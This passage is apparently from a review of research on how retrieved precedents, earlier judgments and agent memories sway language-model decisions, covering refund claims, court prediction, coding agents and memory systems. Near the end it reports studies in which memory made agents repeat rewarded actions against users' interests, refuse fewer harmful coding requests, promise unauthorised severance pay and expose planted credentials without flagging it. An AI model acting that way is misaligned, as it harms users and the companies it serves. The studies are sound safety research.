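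Instructions reduced the label effect but did not eliminate it. DeepSeek's effect fell from 39.0 to 21.8 points when the researchers told it that past decisions might contain recording errors and to decide by the written criteria. A blunter instruction not to rely on recorded decisions lowered it only to 29.1. On the invented policies, letting DeepSeek reason in writing before it answered reduced the effect from 55.1 to 37.5 points, and presenting the cases as a user's message, the model's own message or the output of a search tool made little difference.

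### Borrowed cases and retrieved cases

The label effect depended heavily on how closely the past cases resembled the request. Yao and colleagues replaced each request's near-copies with those written for another, randomly chosen request under the same policy. DeepSeek's label effect fell from 39.6 points to 6.3, which was too small to detect. A facts contrast remained, though it shrank from −30.3 points to −16.7.

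BM25 then chose three cases from a store of all 780 near-copies. When a request's own near-copies were removed, BM25 returned cases written for other requests, and their labels moved approval by 25.1 points. With the near-copies back in the store, the effect was 71.0 points. These figures come from separate experiments, but they suggest that ranking by similarity selects the cases whose labels DeepSeek is most likely to copy.

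Wrong labels in the store can affect a model's new decisions. Reversing every stored label moved DeepSeek's approvals 24.9 points toward the false labels, or 15.6 points when near-copies of the request were excluded. The researchers detected no such shift for Opus or Sol.

An operator can correct false labels, but the results with correct labels are more troubling because a correctly labelled near-copy usually doesn't settle a close call. A refund for a rental with no running water doesn't entitle a guest to one for short showers, and a refusal over a crooked shower head doesn't rule one out. A factor-based test of precedent would treat neither as binding. A model that copied the outcomes would have approved nearly every case shown with the first kind of precedent and almost none shown with the second. One that ignored them would have stayed near 51.5 per cent. DeepSeek approved 40.0 per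 cent with the first kind and 32.1 per cent with the second. Its approvals fell both times because the precedents' labels and facts had opposite effects, and the effect that lowered approvals was stronger.

Three annotators judged 40 of the requests from the policy alone, without knowing the experimental conditions or the intended answers, so that the models' decisions could be compared with people's. They agreed on an approval or denial for 39. Without past cases, Sol gave the same answer as the annotators in 94.9 per cent of decisions. Retrieved cases with correct labels lowered Sol's agreement by 15.4 percentage points and Opus's by 19.7. Auditing the labels would not have prevented this, since every label was already correct. Reversing the labels raised Opus's agreement by 12.0 points from that lower level, while it lowered DeepSeek's by 23.9.

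The human answers are an imperfect standard. The policy did not directly decide the outcome for 35 of the 40 requests, so some of Sol's new disagreements with the annotators may be reasonable. But the policy and the requests hadn't changed, and Sol had almost always agreed with the annotators before it saw the retrieved cases.

### Why stronger cases lead to denials

Yao and colleagues offer two explanations for the facts contrast. The first is discriminative inference, in which the model compares the request with the approve-side cases and treats whatever the request lacks as a reason to deny it. For example, the guest had some hot water, while the guest in an approve-side case had none, so the model concludes that the fault was minor. Lawyers distinguish precedents in a similar way, but the model may rely on a difference that is not decisive under the policy. The second explanation is a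 contrast bias, in which the severe cases raise the standard and make any request seen beside them look weaker.

Both explanations predict a negative F, so the researchers compared requests that the annotators would approve with requests that they would deny. A model that inferred only the differences that matter would lower its approvals mainly among the requests that deserve denial. DeepSeek's facts contrast was −24.6 points in the first group and −25.0 in the second. This counts against a consistently accurate inference but doesn't rule out the first explanation, which also covers models that treat harmless differences as decisive. The borrowed cases don't settle the question either. A contrast bias would naturally carry over to cases from another request, but a model could also list what the present request lacks compared with them.

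The materials limit how far these results generalise. Yao and colleagues wrote the requests and near-copies with an AI assistant, and few real stores hold twelve near-copies of every request. The store without near-copies is closer to ordinary retrieval, but its cases are also constructed. Each decision was made in a single call, and the model could not ask for more evidence or pass the case to a person. The requests were also close calls for DeepSeek in particular, and the first selection was noisy. In 34 further decisions on each request, only 24 of the 65 requests stayed between 25 and 75 per cent approval. DeepSeek's label effect was 35.1 points on those 24 and 41.5 points on the rest, so it was not limited to requests that remained close calls.

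### When past decisions improve accuracy

Chen and Zhang reached a more favourable result with case law grounding, and differences in design partly explain it. The model reads each of the 15 most similar past cases in a separate call and classifies it as a precedent or as a case that doesn't apply. The answer is the most common decision among the precedents, rather than a verdict from the model. If decisions tie, the one with the nearest precedent is chosen.

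They also ran the procedure with 95 people, some from the Reddit communities concerned and the rest from a survey platform. In four of the five groups, the decisions derived from the precedents that people selected were 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points more accurate than decisions made from written rules. After reviewing the cases, the same people gave a final decision of their own, which could depart from the precedents. In those four groups, these final decisions were not significantly more accurate than the rule-based ones. In the fifth group, a forum where people judge one another's personal disputes, people's final decisions were 20.0 points more accurate than the rule-based ones, but the decisions derived from precedents were not significantly more accurate.

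So for people, seeing similar cases usually did little on its own, and most of the benefit came from a procedure that made them judge each case and then held them to the result. Chen and Zhang did not test free decisions with the language model because the 15 cases would not fit in its context. The models that Yao and colleagues tested did decide freely, since they received all the cases at once and could use them in any way.

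The two studies also measured success differently. Chen and Zhang counted a decision as right if it matched what the moderators had done or how the group had rated the post. Past decisions are direct evidence of how moderators and the group judge posts. When a warranty claim is decided under explicit criteria, a past decision provides less useful information and may lead the model away from a rule that already covers the case.

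The accuracy gains are real, but they don't establish that marking each case enables the model to reject near-miss cases. Chen and Zhang define a case as not applying if it differs in critical aspects, so that the argument for the past decision would not carry over. But in their instructions to the model, a past decision counts as relevant if the new comment "exhibits some similarities" to the old one, and near-miss cases easily meet that condition.

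The procedure also has no way to abstain. If the model rejects all 15 cases, the tie-breaking rule treats them as equal and adopts the decision of the nearest, even though the model has judged that case not to apply. As more cases were retrieved, accuracy levelled off at three in one group but was still improving at ten in another. It was unpredictable with only one or three.

### Predicting court judgments

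*Precedent-Enhanced Legal Judgment Prediction with LLM and Domain-Model Collaboration* (2023) tests retrieval of real precedents with PLJP, a system that predicts court decisions in Chinese criminal cases from the facts. A small trained model proposes three possible outcomes, such as three charges. The retriever finds the most similar past case with each outcome, and a language model compares these cases with the new facts. Removing the precedents cut accuracy on cases from after 2022 from 94.2 to 83.5 per cent for charges, and from 43.5 to 35.8 per cent for prison terms.

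One defendant in the test set had rented cars and fraudulently sold them. Two other systems predicted "contract fraud", perhaps because the word "contract" appeared in the facts. PLJP predicted the correct charge, plain fraud, because the crime did not take place during the contracting itself. Its retriever makes this kind of comparison likely because it selects three precedents with different outcomes. Unlike the three cracked-screen claims, these precedents can never all support the same outcome, so the model has to look for the differences between them. The precedents alone were not enough, since accuracy fell to 42.3 per cent without the trained model's list of possible charges.

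In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models on Legal Judgment Prediction*, Shui, Cao and colleagues (2023) tested five models, including GPT-4 and ChatGPT, on 560 Chinese cases covering 112 charges. The case ranked first by BM25, an ordinary retrieval method, had the same charge as the new case only 48.0 per cent of the time, which corresponds to p in the earlier calculations. A majority vote of the top 17 cases was right 57.7 per cent of the time, even though p was below one half, because the wrong cases were spread over many charges. Voting does not have this advantage when the only outcomes are approval and denial, since every wrong case then supports the same wrong answer.

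Similar cases improved the models' predictions, most of all for GPT-4 and ChatGPT. Showing the same two common cases with every request hardly helped and sometimes did harm, so the benefit came from the content of the similar cases and not from seeing the format of an answer. Shui and colleagues also simulated retrievers of different quality by controlling how many requests received a past case with the right charge. ChatGPT's accuracy rose as the retriever improved, but once the retriever was good enough, copying the retrieved charge would have been more accurate, because ChatGPT overrode good precedents as well as bad ones. These are old models, and the 2026 results for Opus and Sol suggest that models have since become more resistant to copying.

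Prison terms are harder to predict because they often depend on a detail that a similar case may not share. *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses a defendant in Hunan province who took 50,000 yuan by fraud, then confessed and compensated the victim. Hunan's sentencing guidelines class that sum as "huge", which puts the starting range at three to ten years, and the court imposed three years. PLJP cited the correct article of the criminal code but missed the local threshold and recommended one to two years. Because the cited article does cover fraud, the error is hard to see without the guideline. A precedent from a province with a higher threshold could match every other fact and still support the wrong sentence.

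Chen and colleagues gave the model Qwen3-8B access to statutes, legal books, sentencing guidelines and more than ten million past judgments. Its accuracy on prison terms was 29.0 per cent, up from 22.7 per cent when it reasoned from the facts alone. With statutes as the only source, accuracy was 28.1 per cent, so the past judgments, books and guidelines together added less than a percentage point. These sources added more after the researchers trained the model to decide what to look up. The fully trained system reached 44.3 per cent.

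*NyayaRAG* (Nigam, Patnaik and colleagues, 2025) had a small Llama model predict and explain decisions of India's Supreme Court. Legal experts scored the explanations 5.2 out of 10 when the model saw a summary of the case, 4.9 when it also saw the three most similar past cases, and 4.6 when it saw the precedents cited in the judgment. Adding the relevant statutes raised the score to 5.5. Irrelevance can't fully explain the lower scores, since explanations scored lowest when the model saw precedents cited in the actual judgment. The model may have struggled to use several long cases at once. The reported accuracy figures don't help identify the cause, because the rows for similar cases and cited precedents appear to share some numbers.

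Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues (2026) argue in *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor* that discussions of clinical AI concentrate on invented statements and neglect recall errors, in which a system fails to find patient data it needs. This is a perspective article, not an experiment with similar patients, but recall errors can combine with the retrieval of irrelevant precedents. An agent might retrieve a similar patient's successful treatment and miss the present patient's allergy to the drug, leaving it with a genuine case to cite and no record of the fact that makes the case inapplicable.

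### Anchoring by earlier judgments

Past decisions can also influence a model without being retrieved as precedents. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) asked 12 models yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready for production, a comment was appropriate or a meal was healthy. Each item appeared alone or after 5 to 50 exchanges about other items. The answers in those exchanges were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly split.

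The history changed the model's most common answer in 15.3 per cent of comparisons. The figure was 29.3 per cent for code, where the standard is vague, and 6.4 per cent for meals. Five earlier exchanges had as much effect as fifty. The effect was about twice as large on items that a model answered inconsistently when shown them alone, which fits Yao and colleagues' choice to study close calls.

The direction of the shift is less certain. Temkit interprets the average shift of about five percentage points as a move toward "no". But under the paper's formula, the negative score for a mostly negative history means that "no" answers became less common. In a follow-up that read the probabilities of two models directly, both mostly positive and mostly negative histories made "yes" more likely. The experiment is good evidence that unrelated earlier verdicts change later ones, but weaker evidence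 that models imitate the earlier ones.

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with or without a note saying the text was a revision and had previously received a certain score. The earlier score was a random number below the pass mark of 4. Seven models gave lower scores when they saw the note. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's pass rate fell by 22.3 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 14.4. The note also contained other details, so the earlier score alone may not explain the whole drop.

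They then gave GPT-4.1 441 messages from a company's compliance system, each with a correct label supplied by a person. An earlier classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 labelled 21.6 per cent of these correctly without the note and 11.3 per cent when the note included the classifier's wrong label. The classifier had labelled the other 219 correctly, so the researchers supplied a false earlier label for these. GPT-4.1 judged 167 of them correctly without the note, but changed 17 of those answers to the false label when it was supplied. An earlier verdict on the same message, unlike a near-miss precedent, concerns the same facts, so a check of whether it applies would pass it even when it is wrong.

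Warning the model to disregard earlier judgments gave mixed results. On the compliance messages that the classifier got right, the warning removed the average loss of accuracy, although seven correct answers still changed to the false label. On one scoring task with the same model, the warning did not reduce the drop in scores, and asking for step-by-step reasoning made the drop larger. Kapetanovic and colleagues therefore advise leaving irrelevant earlier judgments out of the model's context where the workflow allows it. Temkit likewise recommends a fresh context for each item. An agent that decides by precedent can't follow this advice completely, because it needs past decisions in its context.

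## Experiments with agents that reuse their own past tasks

Many agents keep a memory of their past tasks, or of lessons drawn from them, and search it when a new task arrives. The precedents they find come from their own decisions, whereas Yao and colleagues wrote the ones their models saw, and judges made the ones in the court studies. An agent's bad decision can therefore become a precedent that it later follows.

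A claims file records a clerk's decision, whereas the labels in an agent's memory usually record whether a task succeeded, as judged by a test, a customer's rating or the agent itself. A task may take dozens of actions, and a record of success doesn't show which ones mattered or when they would work again.

The invented seller shows how such a store can deteriorate. In the earlier calculation, one in ten cracked-screen claims came from a customer without accident cover, and the agent wrongly approved 72.9 per cent of these claims. Suppose the agent now handles as many new claims as the store already holds, and every decision is saved. When the three retrieved cases disagree, people decide the claim correctly. Approvals still rise from 90 to 93.6 per cent of the store, and the agent then approves 82.0 per cent of claims from customers without cover. The first errors came from inapplicable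 cases, but once saved, they become cases with wrong labels.

### What three agents copied from their memories

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran three agents through long series of tasks. One wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about electronic health records, one planned a car's path over the next three seconds, and one identified attacks from the network traffic of connected devices. For each task, the agent retrieved one to four similar past tasks and used them as examples. Most runs used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now old.

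Each agent began with 100 or 180 examples, and the researchers compared four rules for adding more. The strictest rule kept a finished task only if its output matched the known right answer. This check stood in for review by a careful person.

| What the agent added to its memory | Health records | Driving | Intrusion detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every finished task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
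| Tasks that a language model judged successful | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Only tasks with the right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

An agent that stored everything did worse on health records and driving than one that stored nothing new. Strict selection more than doubled accuracy on health records, and the final memory was less than half the size of the store-everything agent's. The storage rules made little difference to intrusion detection.

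Xiong and colleagues attribute the pattern to what they call experience following, in which an agent's output tends to resemble a stored output when the new task closely resembles the retrieved one. This correlation alone is weak evidence of copying, because similar tasks often have similar correct answers. The correlation is also between running averages, which can rise together as the memory fills.

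A second comparison, using the driving agent, is more convincing because only the stored outputs differed. The researchers kept the same retrieved tasks but replaced the agent's stored outputs with the correct paths. The agent did better with the corrected examples from the start, and under the two looser rules the gap widened as the run went on. Errors in the stored outputs must therefore have lowered later performance. Xiong and colleagues call this error propagation. Adding random errors to the initial memory also made performance decline rapidly.

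Strict selection removes wrong cases but not inapplicable ones, since every case it keeps was right for its own task. Even with strict selection, the health-record agent failed more than 60 per cent of its tasks. The comparison doesn't include an agent without memory, so it can't show how many of those failures came from following a correct but inapplicable example.

The researchers' second concern, misaligned experience replay, seems closer to this problem because they describe it as harm from outdated or irrelevant experiences. They identify it by finding records that resemble a new task but lead to a dissimilar output, so they catch cases that the agent departed from. If an agent copied a past case that resembled the new task but didn't quite fit it, both the tasks and the outputs would be similar, and the result would look like successful experience following.

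To remove unhelpful records, Xiong and colleagues proposed deleting them according to their history. Let f be the number of times the agent has retrieved a record, and let uₘ be the quality of its output on the m-th of those occasions. The agent deletes the record if

f > n and (1/f) Σ uₘ ≤ β

For health records under strict evaluation, n was 5 and β was 0.7. If each output scores 1 when right and 0 when wrong, a stored record is deleted once the agent has used it in more than five tasks and succeeded in 70 per cent of them or fewer.

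| Evaluator and deletion rule | Health records | Driving | Intrusion detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, no deletion | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| Strict, history-based deletion | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |
| Language model, no deletion | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Language model, history-based deletion | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% |

Deleting records from memory helped all three agents when the evaluator had the right answers. When the evaluator was a language model, deletion made the driving and intrusion detection agents perform worse than agents that had never added to their memory. A weak evaluator lets bad records into memory and then deletes good ones. Most operators are closer to this second case, because an agent is of little use when the right answers are already known.

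Even a perfect evaluator wouldn't delete the past claims in the cracked-screen example. If nine in ten new customers have accident cover, an approved claim from a covered customer supports the right outcome 90 per cent of the time, well above the threshold. The seller should keep it for those nine customers. The error is matching it with the tenth, and deleting records can't correct that.

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 showed similar trends in further runs of the driving agent, but these models are also old, and the strongest current models may copy less.

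### Wrong lessons and lessons outside their scope

*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a more recent experiment, distinguishes wrong records from inapplicable ones. It tested agents built on DeepSeek V4 Flash in household, science and crafting games, in everyday tasks using phone and shopping apps, and at a simulated retail service desk. Five memory systems turned the agents' earlier runs into short lessons or procedures.

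The researchers collected 355 failures on tasks the agent had solved in all three runs without memory. A language model acting as judge compared each failed run with a successful one, found the first step where they diverged, and looked for an item in memory that explained the change.

| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The item was wrong | 70 | A lesson that a lamp task ends once the object is beside the lit lamp, when the agent must be holding it |
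| A sound item, applied outside its scope | 41 | A lesson about replying to requests for information, applied to a request for a purchase |
| A sound item, misread or stretched | 45 | A rule that an order's items can change only once, taken to mean that its address can change repeatedly |
| A sound item, followed when a better one was available | 28 | A lesson on searching for contacts, followed without another on reading every page of results |
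| No link to memory | 171 | Topping up an account before a payment, which no lesson recommended |

The first four causes account for 184 failures, or 52 per cent. The 41 failures in the second row correspond to inapplicable precedents. They make up 12 per cent of all failures and 22 per cent of those linked to memory.

In the purchase example, a user asked the agent to do whatever Ronald's latest text message requested. Ronald had asked the user to place an Amazon order and request the cost through the payment app Venmo. The agent did both, then recalled a lesson about sending contacts the information they ask for, cited it, and texted Ronald a confirmation. The run failed because the text created a new phone record, which the task's checks did not allow. Without memory, the agent had stopped after the order and the payment request.

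The lesson was sound for the situation it described, and the agent openly relied on it in its reasoning. A real user might not have minded the extra message, but an agent could make the same error with a payment instead of a text.

The count of 41 could be too low or too high. The judge's instructions put a sound but out-of-scope lesson in the fourth category if the memory also held a better one, so some of the 28 failures in that category may also involve inapplicable lessons. A lesson could also influence an agent without leaving a recognisable trace in its reasoning or actions. The count could be too high because, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, the labels describe the agent's stated reasoning, which may differ from what produced the outcome.

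The mix of causes varied by memory system. ExpeL, which writes general rules, had 31 failures from wrong items and 5 from items used outside their scope. Agent Workflow Memory, which extracts procedures from successful runs, had 2 failures from wrong items and 11 from items used outside their scope. These numbers are small, but they fit the expectation that an agent can still apply items in the wrong situations when its memory contains few errors.

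### Failures that would have happened anyway

Average accuracy hides failures of this kind, because tasks that memory helps the agent solve offset the ones it makes the agent fail. Lee and colleagues therefore measure the two separately. Let Bᵢ be 1 if the agent solved task i in at least two of three runs without memory, and 0 otherwise. Let Mᵢₜ be 1 if it solved the task in trial t with memory, and 0 if it failed. Then

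Gain = Pr(Mᵢₜ = 1 | Bᵢ = 0)

Regression = Pr(Mᵢₜ = 0 | Bᵢ = 1)

Gain is the success rate on tasks the agent usually failed without memory, and Regression is the failure rate on tasks it usually solved.

An agent's results also vary from run to run. When the researchers ran the agent three more times without memory, it failed 9.7 per cent of the time on tasks that counted as solved. A task that an agent solves four times in five will usually pass the two-out-of-three test, but the agent will still fail it in a fifth of later runs. A failure after a memory is added is therefore weak evidence against the memory unless it is compared with this background rate. Many of the 171 failures with no link to memory are probably due to this variation.

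An agent given one set of lessons had a Regression of 6.5 per cent, lower than the rerun's. This means that on tasks the agent could already solve, the lessons prevented more failures than they caused. The judge still traced 15 failures in this condition to wrong lessons and 11 to lessons applied outside their scope. The three existing memory systems in the comparison had Regression rates similar to or higher than the rerun's.

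Regression fell to 4.5 per cent when the researchers linked the same lessons to the runs they came from, in a system called WikiTrace. Each lesson gives an action, the conditions for it and its source run, with links to a summary of why that run succeeded or failed and to its complete log. The researchers instruct the agent to open these sources when a lesson lacks detail, comes from a failed run or conflicts with another lesson, or when an action fails. In the crafting game, for example, one lesson ruled out a procedure that another recommended. The agent opened the log of a successful run, saw that the procedure had worked and completed the task.

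The average score across the eight test suites was 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with WikiTrace. Failures from out-of-scope lessons fell from 11 to 6, and those from wrong lessons fell from 15 to 7. Lessons from failed runs carried the most risk. When the memory contained only those, Regression in the crafting game was 9.3 per cent with the lessons alone and 7.1 per cent with WikiTrace.

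Lee and colleagues attribute the improvement to the source runs, but the comparison also changed the agent's instructions by telling it to question its lessons. In text-game runs where the WikiTrace agent opened no source, it still outscored the agent that had only lessons, and it reported using 19 to 28 per cent fewer lessons. Using lessons more selectively may explain part of the benefit.

Opening a source helped most after something had visibly gone wrong. In the text games, looking up a past run gave the agent a lead of 10.4 points over using lessons alone when a problem had prompted the lookup, and 3.7 points when there was no problem. A game makes some errors visible by rejecting impossible commands, but a payment system will usually process a refund that the company doesn't owe. WikiTrace's instructions wouldn't prompt the agent to check the cracked-screen claims either, because the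 claims are detailed, successful and agree with each other. Their source files would show that all three customers had accident cover, but the agent would have no particular reason to open them.

Of these tests, the retail service desk is the most similar to a refund agent's work, and memory helped little there. The agent scored 86.8 without memory, 85.1 with the lessons alone and 88.2 with WikiTrace, while the three existing systems scored between 82.5 and 86.4. Most of these differences are within the variation between trials.

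### Coding agents and negative transfer

Programming offers many opportunities for this kind of error, because two tasks can share a language, a tool or even a file and still need different solutions. Researchers call the resulting harm negative transfer. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Transfer Learning*, tested coding agents on six benchmarks, each time with memories drawn only from other benchmarks. With GPT-5-mini, short general lessons raised the average score from 52.3 to 56.0 per cent, so distant experience was useful overall. The researchers then examined tasks that the agent had solved without memory and failed with it, and found three main patterns:

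- **Domain-mismatched anchoring.** A memory resembles the task on the surface but has a different structure, and the agent adopts its assumptions.
- **False validation confidence.** Memories about testing lead the agent to trust its own superficial checks over the formal requirements.
- **Misapplied best practice.** The agent follows a routine that worked elsewhere even though the new task calls for something different.

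In one failure, an agent working on a C++ task applied a file-writing routine for R, where it was presumably fine. The first and third patterns involve inapplicable experience, while the second also includes misreadings, such as treating advice to test thoroughly as permission to take a shortcut.

Kim and colleagues suspected that the retriever was the problem and tried two fixes on three of the benchmarks. A language model either chose the three most helpful memories from 20 candidates or rewrote the retrieved memories to suit the task. Choosing memories gave an average score of 59.8 per cent and rewriting them gave 60.8, compared with 63.0 for plain similarity search and 58.4 without memory. Kim and colleagues suggest that an agent can't easily predict at the start what it will need to know many steps later. Judging only once, before work begins, whether a memory applies has the same weakness.

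Researchers can vary relevance directly by labelling past tasks according to how much they help. In *MemDev-Bench*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with real changes to open-source software. They matched each programming task with earlier changes to the same project and labelled these as strongly related, weakly related or unrelated. An earlier change counted as unrelated if it gave no substantive help, even if it involved the same files. The agent worked through the earlier tasks in order, built a memory from them and then attempted the new one.

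Memory helped the agent solve some tasks it otherwise failed, but it also caused failures on tasks the agent otherwise solved, even when every earlier task was related to the current one. Chen and colleagues conclude that these failures happened mainly because agents reused memories without checking whether they applied.

Adding unrelated tasks to the agent's history seemed to increase harm slightly. On 133 tasks that the agent usually failed without memory, the rate of harm rose from 6.3 to 7.6 per cent for one memory system and from 7.8 to 8.3 per cent for another. The margins of error overlap widely, and the rates fell to 6.9 and 6.1 per cent with the longest histories. Most of the harm was already present with related history alone, so a filter that removed only unrelated tasks would not prevent most of it.

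A belief that was correct in one task can also be wrong in the next. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes this in a test using puzzle games. In one game with mirrored controls, the action that brings two markers together on level 4 is reversed on level 5 and again on level 6. In all three runs with Claude Opus 5, the agent carried the level 4 direction into level 5. Checking the log of level 4 would not have exposed the mistake, because the direction was correct there.

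In one run, the agent corrected the stored direction on level 5, carried the correction into level 6 and failed again. In the other two, it rewrote its program to take the direction as an input on each level. On level 6 it tried both directions and found the right one within a few actions. The better repair stored the variable that decides the outcome and left its value open, much as a determination rule does. It also depended on the agent being able to try different values easily. A claims agent can't approve and deny the same claim to see which works, but it can look up whether the customer has cover.

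According to *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026), a paper on agents that act in physical or simulated surroundings, most memory systems pass on the selected experience without testing whether its assumptions still hold.

### Lessons that lose their conditions

Kim and colleagues found that general lessons transferred better than detailed logs, and that the logs raised the average score only to 53.4 per cent. Turning a case into a lesson can also remove the condition that made it right. Garg, Song and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *MemFail*. They gave four memory systems short texts containing a rule of the form "does this only when that is true", and later asked a question that depended on the condition.

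In one text, a character named Thorne starts building clockwork automatons only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. The stored memories recorded that he builds automatons and keeps a motivation chart, but not the threshold. The model was asked whether Thorne would start one at 5 out of 10. The correct answer was no, but the model replied that he probably wouldn't begin a full build, though he might do some related work.

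When the researchers spread the rule over several sentences, all four systems lost important details while summarising. Using a stronger model inside the memory system did not generally help. Storing each conversation word for word avoided this loss but made facts scattered across several conversations harder to retrieve together.

A claims agent could make the same omission by reducing its three approvals to the lesson "pay for screens cracked in a fall". If the agent kept only that lesson in memory, even a factor-based test of precedent would find no relevant difference, because the stored case no longer records accident cover.

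Repeatedly rewriting stored lessons adds to the damage. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports one comparison in which accuracy was 43.2 per cent when the model kept rewriting its lessons, 50.0 per cent when it could only add new ones, and 76.6 per cent when it used the original runs without summarising them. The models grouped runs that didn't belong together and drew lessons that were too general. Each update built on earlier ones, so small errors accumulated. In the clearest case, an agent became worse at the problems it had used to build its memory.

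These results seem to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that general lessons work better. The distance between tasks probably explains much of the difference. The memories in their study came from other benchmarks, so little could carry over except working habits, such as inspecting the code first and testing a fix. Specific algorithms accounted for only 5.5 per cent of the benefit. An agent facing a problem close to one it has solved can use the details of the earlier solution, and it also needs those details to notice where the two problems differ. Agents that decide by precedent are usually in this position, because their retrievers look for the closest cases.

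### Success labels and long-run safety

Even a complete and accurate record can mislead an agent if success is defined badly. Refunds usually please customers, so an agent that learns from ratings may conclude that refunds are a good response. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the model a history of actions and the feedback on each, followed by a new request.

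In more than 60 per cent of cases, leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeated what had worked before against the interests of the user or the company. None did so without the memory. In one medical case, the agent reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing, advice that might have earned good feedback from anxious patients but was useless for a gunshot wound. The researchers designed the histories to encourage this behaviour, so the 60 per cent figure does not estimate how often it happens in real use.

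They also found that ordinary experience could weaken an agent's refusals. A coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder summarised its strategies over three rounds of software repair tasks. With those summaries in its context, it refused 54.4 per cent of harmful coding requests, down from 99.4 per cent. The agent had apparently applied its strategies for legitimate repairs to requests it should have refused.

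In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked whether harmless daily use makes an agent less safe as its memory grows. Incident counts over time can't show this on their own, because the agent's tasks also change. When the researchers ran an email assistant on a mailbox from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, unsafe replies accumulated with and without memory as the messages became more sensitive.

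They therefore saved copies of the memory at successive points and tested each copy with the same 40 requests, without storing the replies. They attributed a violation to memory only if the reply with memory was unsafe, the matching reply without memory was safe, and the unsafe content could be traced to the memory.

The researchers tested eight memory designs on the Enron mailboxes and in two simulated offices, a medical practice and a university registrar. The violation rate generally rose as the memory grew. In the simulated offices, designs that searched widely through old exchanges reached rates of about 30 to 50 per cent, while one that favoured recent exchanges often stayed between 10 and 20 per cent. Most of the increase remained when the researchers shuffled the earlier exchanges, so the accumulated content mattered more than its order. The researchers chose stress-test requests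 that had caused a violation in a pilot run, so the rates were much higher than ordinary use would produce.

In one example, the agent relied on a precedent that didn't apply. Its memory contained two authorised emails, one offering employee A £15,000 in severance pay and the other offering employee B £25,000. The system had summarised them as a range of £15,000 to £25,000 for European staff. When employee C asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000, although neither offer entitled C to anything.

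The automated judge in the office experiments reported too many violations. In 855 pairs of replies that a human reviewer also checked, it found all 81 violations caused by memory but reported another 80 that the reviewer rejected. Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that these errors don't depend on the size of the memory and so can't explain the upward trend. This is doubtful for one type of error, in which the judge mistook a person's own records for a leak of someone else's, because a fuller memory is more likely to return such records.

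Their second experiment replaced the judge with a program that searched the agents' outputs for planted passwords and keys. The agents operated a developer's computer. In each of 20 tasks, the agent was encouraged to follow its own earlier note about a routine procedure, and doing so could expose one of these secrets. The researchers kept the note fixed and surrounded it with up to 20,000 tokens (word fragments) of harmless, unrelated work.

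The note was the same throughout, but agents followed it unsafely more often as the amount of unrelated text around it grew. This happened in all seven combinations of model and platform, and no agent ever flagged the exposure. GPT-5.4's violation rate reached 10 per cent on one platform and 30 per cent on the other, a difference of only four tasks out of 20. Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest that the extra text diluted the agent's attention to safety instructions and made work near credentials seem normal, but the experiment can't separate these explanations.

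## Experiments with irrelevant passages, and measurements inside the model

An agent's memory holds so many texts that the effect of any single one is hard to isolate. This is easier in question answering, where each question has a known answer. Researchers can ask a question with and without one extra passage and attribute the difference to that passage. Although trivia questions are very different from refund claims, both require the model to notice when a retrieved passage looks relevant but isn't.

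In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added one irrelevant sentence to school mathematics problems, and models solved fewer of them. Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024) found in *The Power of Noise* that irrelevant passages lowered accuracy when they resembled the question but lacked the answer, while random ones sometimes raised it, by as much as 35 per cent.

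The benefit of random passages has not held up well. *The Powerless Noise* (Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the main findings with the original set-up, which used small models at reduced numerical precision and cut answers off after 15 tokens. When newer models were given ordinary chat prompts and allowed 100 tokens, the benefit shrank or disappeared. Truncated and malformed answers had contributed substantially to the original pattern.

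### The distracting effect

A distractor is a passage that doesn't help answer the question but can draw the model to a wrong answer. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, proposed a way to measure how strongly a passage does this. They gave a model a question q and one irrelevant passage p, and told it to answer from the passage or to output NO-RESPONSE if the passage contained no answer. The distracting effect is the probability that the model fails to abstain:

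DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

The correct response is always to abstain, so a score of 0.9 means the model has a one-in-ten chance of responding correctly. Its answer can still be right when the score is high, because the model may ignore the instruction and answer from its own knowledge. The researchers therefore use the score mainly to rank passages for the same question.

They collected some distractors with a retriever and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write four other kinds.

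| Kind | What the passage contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Related topic | A closely related subject, without the answer | For Abraham Lincoln's date of birth, his son Robert's |
| Hypothetical | A different answer that holds in another situation | For the traditional fifth-anniversary gift, a hunting trip in ancient Rome |
| Negation | A wrong answer, mentioned in order to deny it | "It is a common misconception that students do not pay tax on earnings" |
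| Modal statement | A wrong answer, marked as uncertain | The pyramids may have been built with an encircling embankment |

Of these four, modal statements were the most distracting on average and related-topic passages were the least. A passage seems to distract more by containing something that could be mistaken for an answer than by being on topic. A retrieved precedent always contains such a thing, because its label is one of the two possible decisions.

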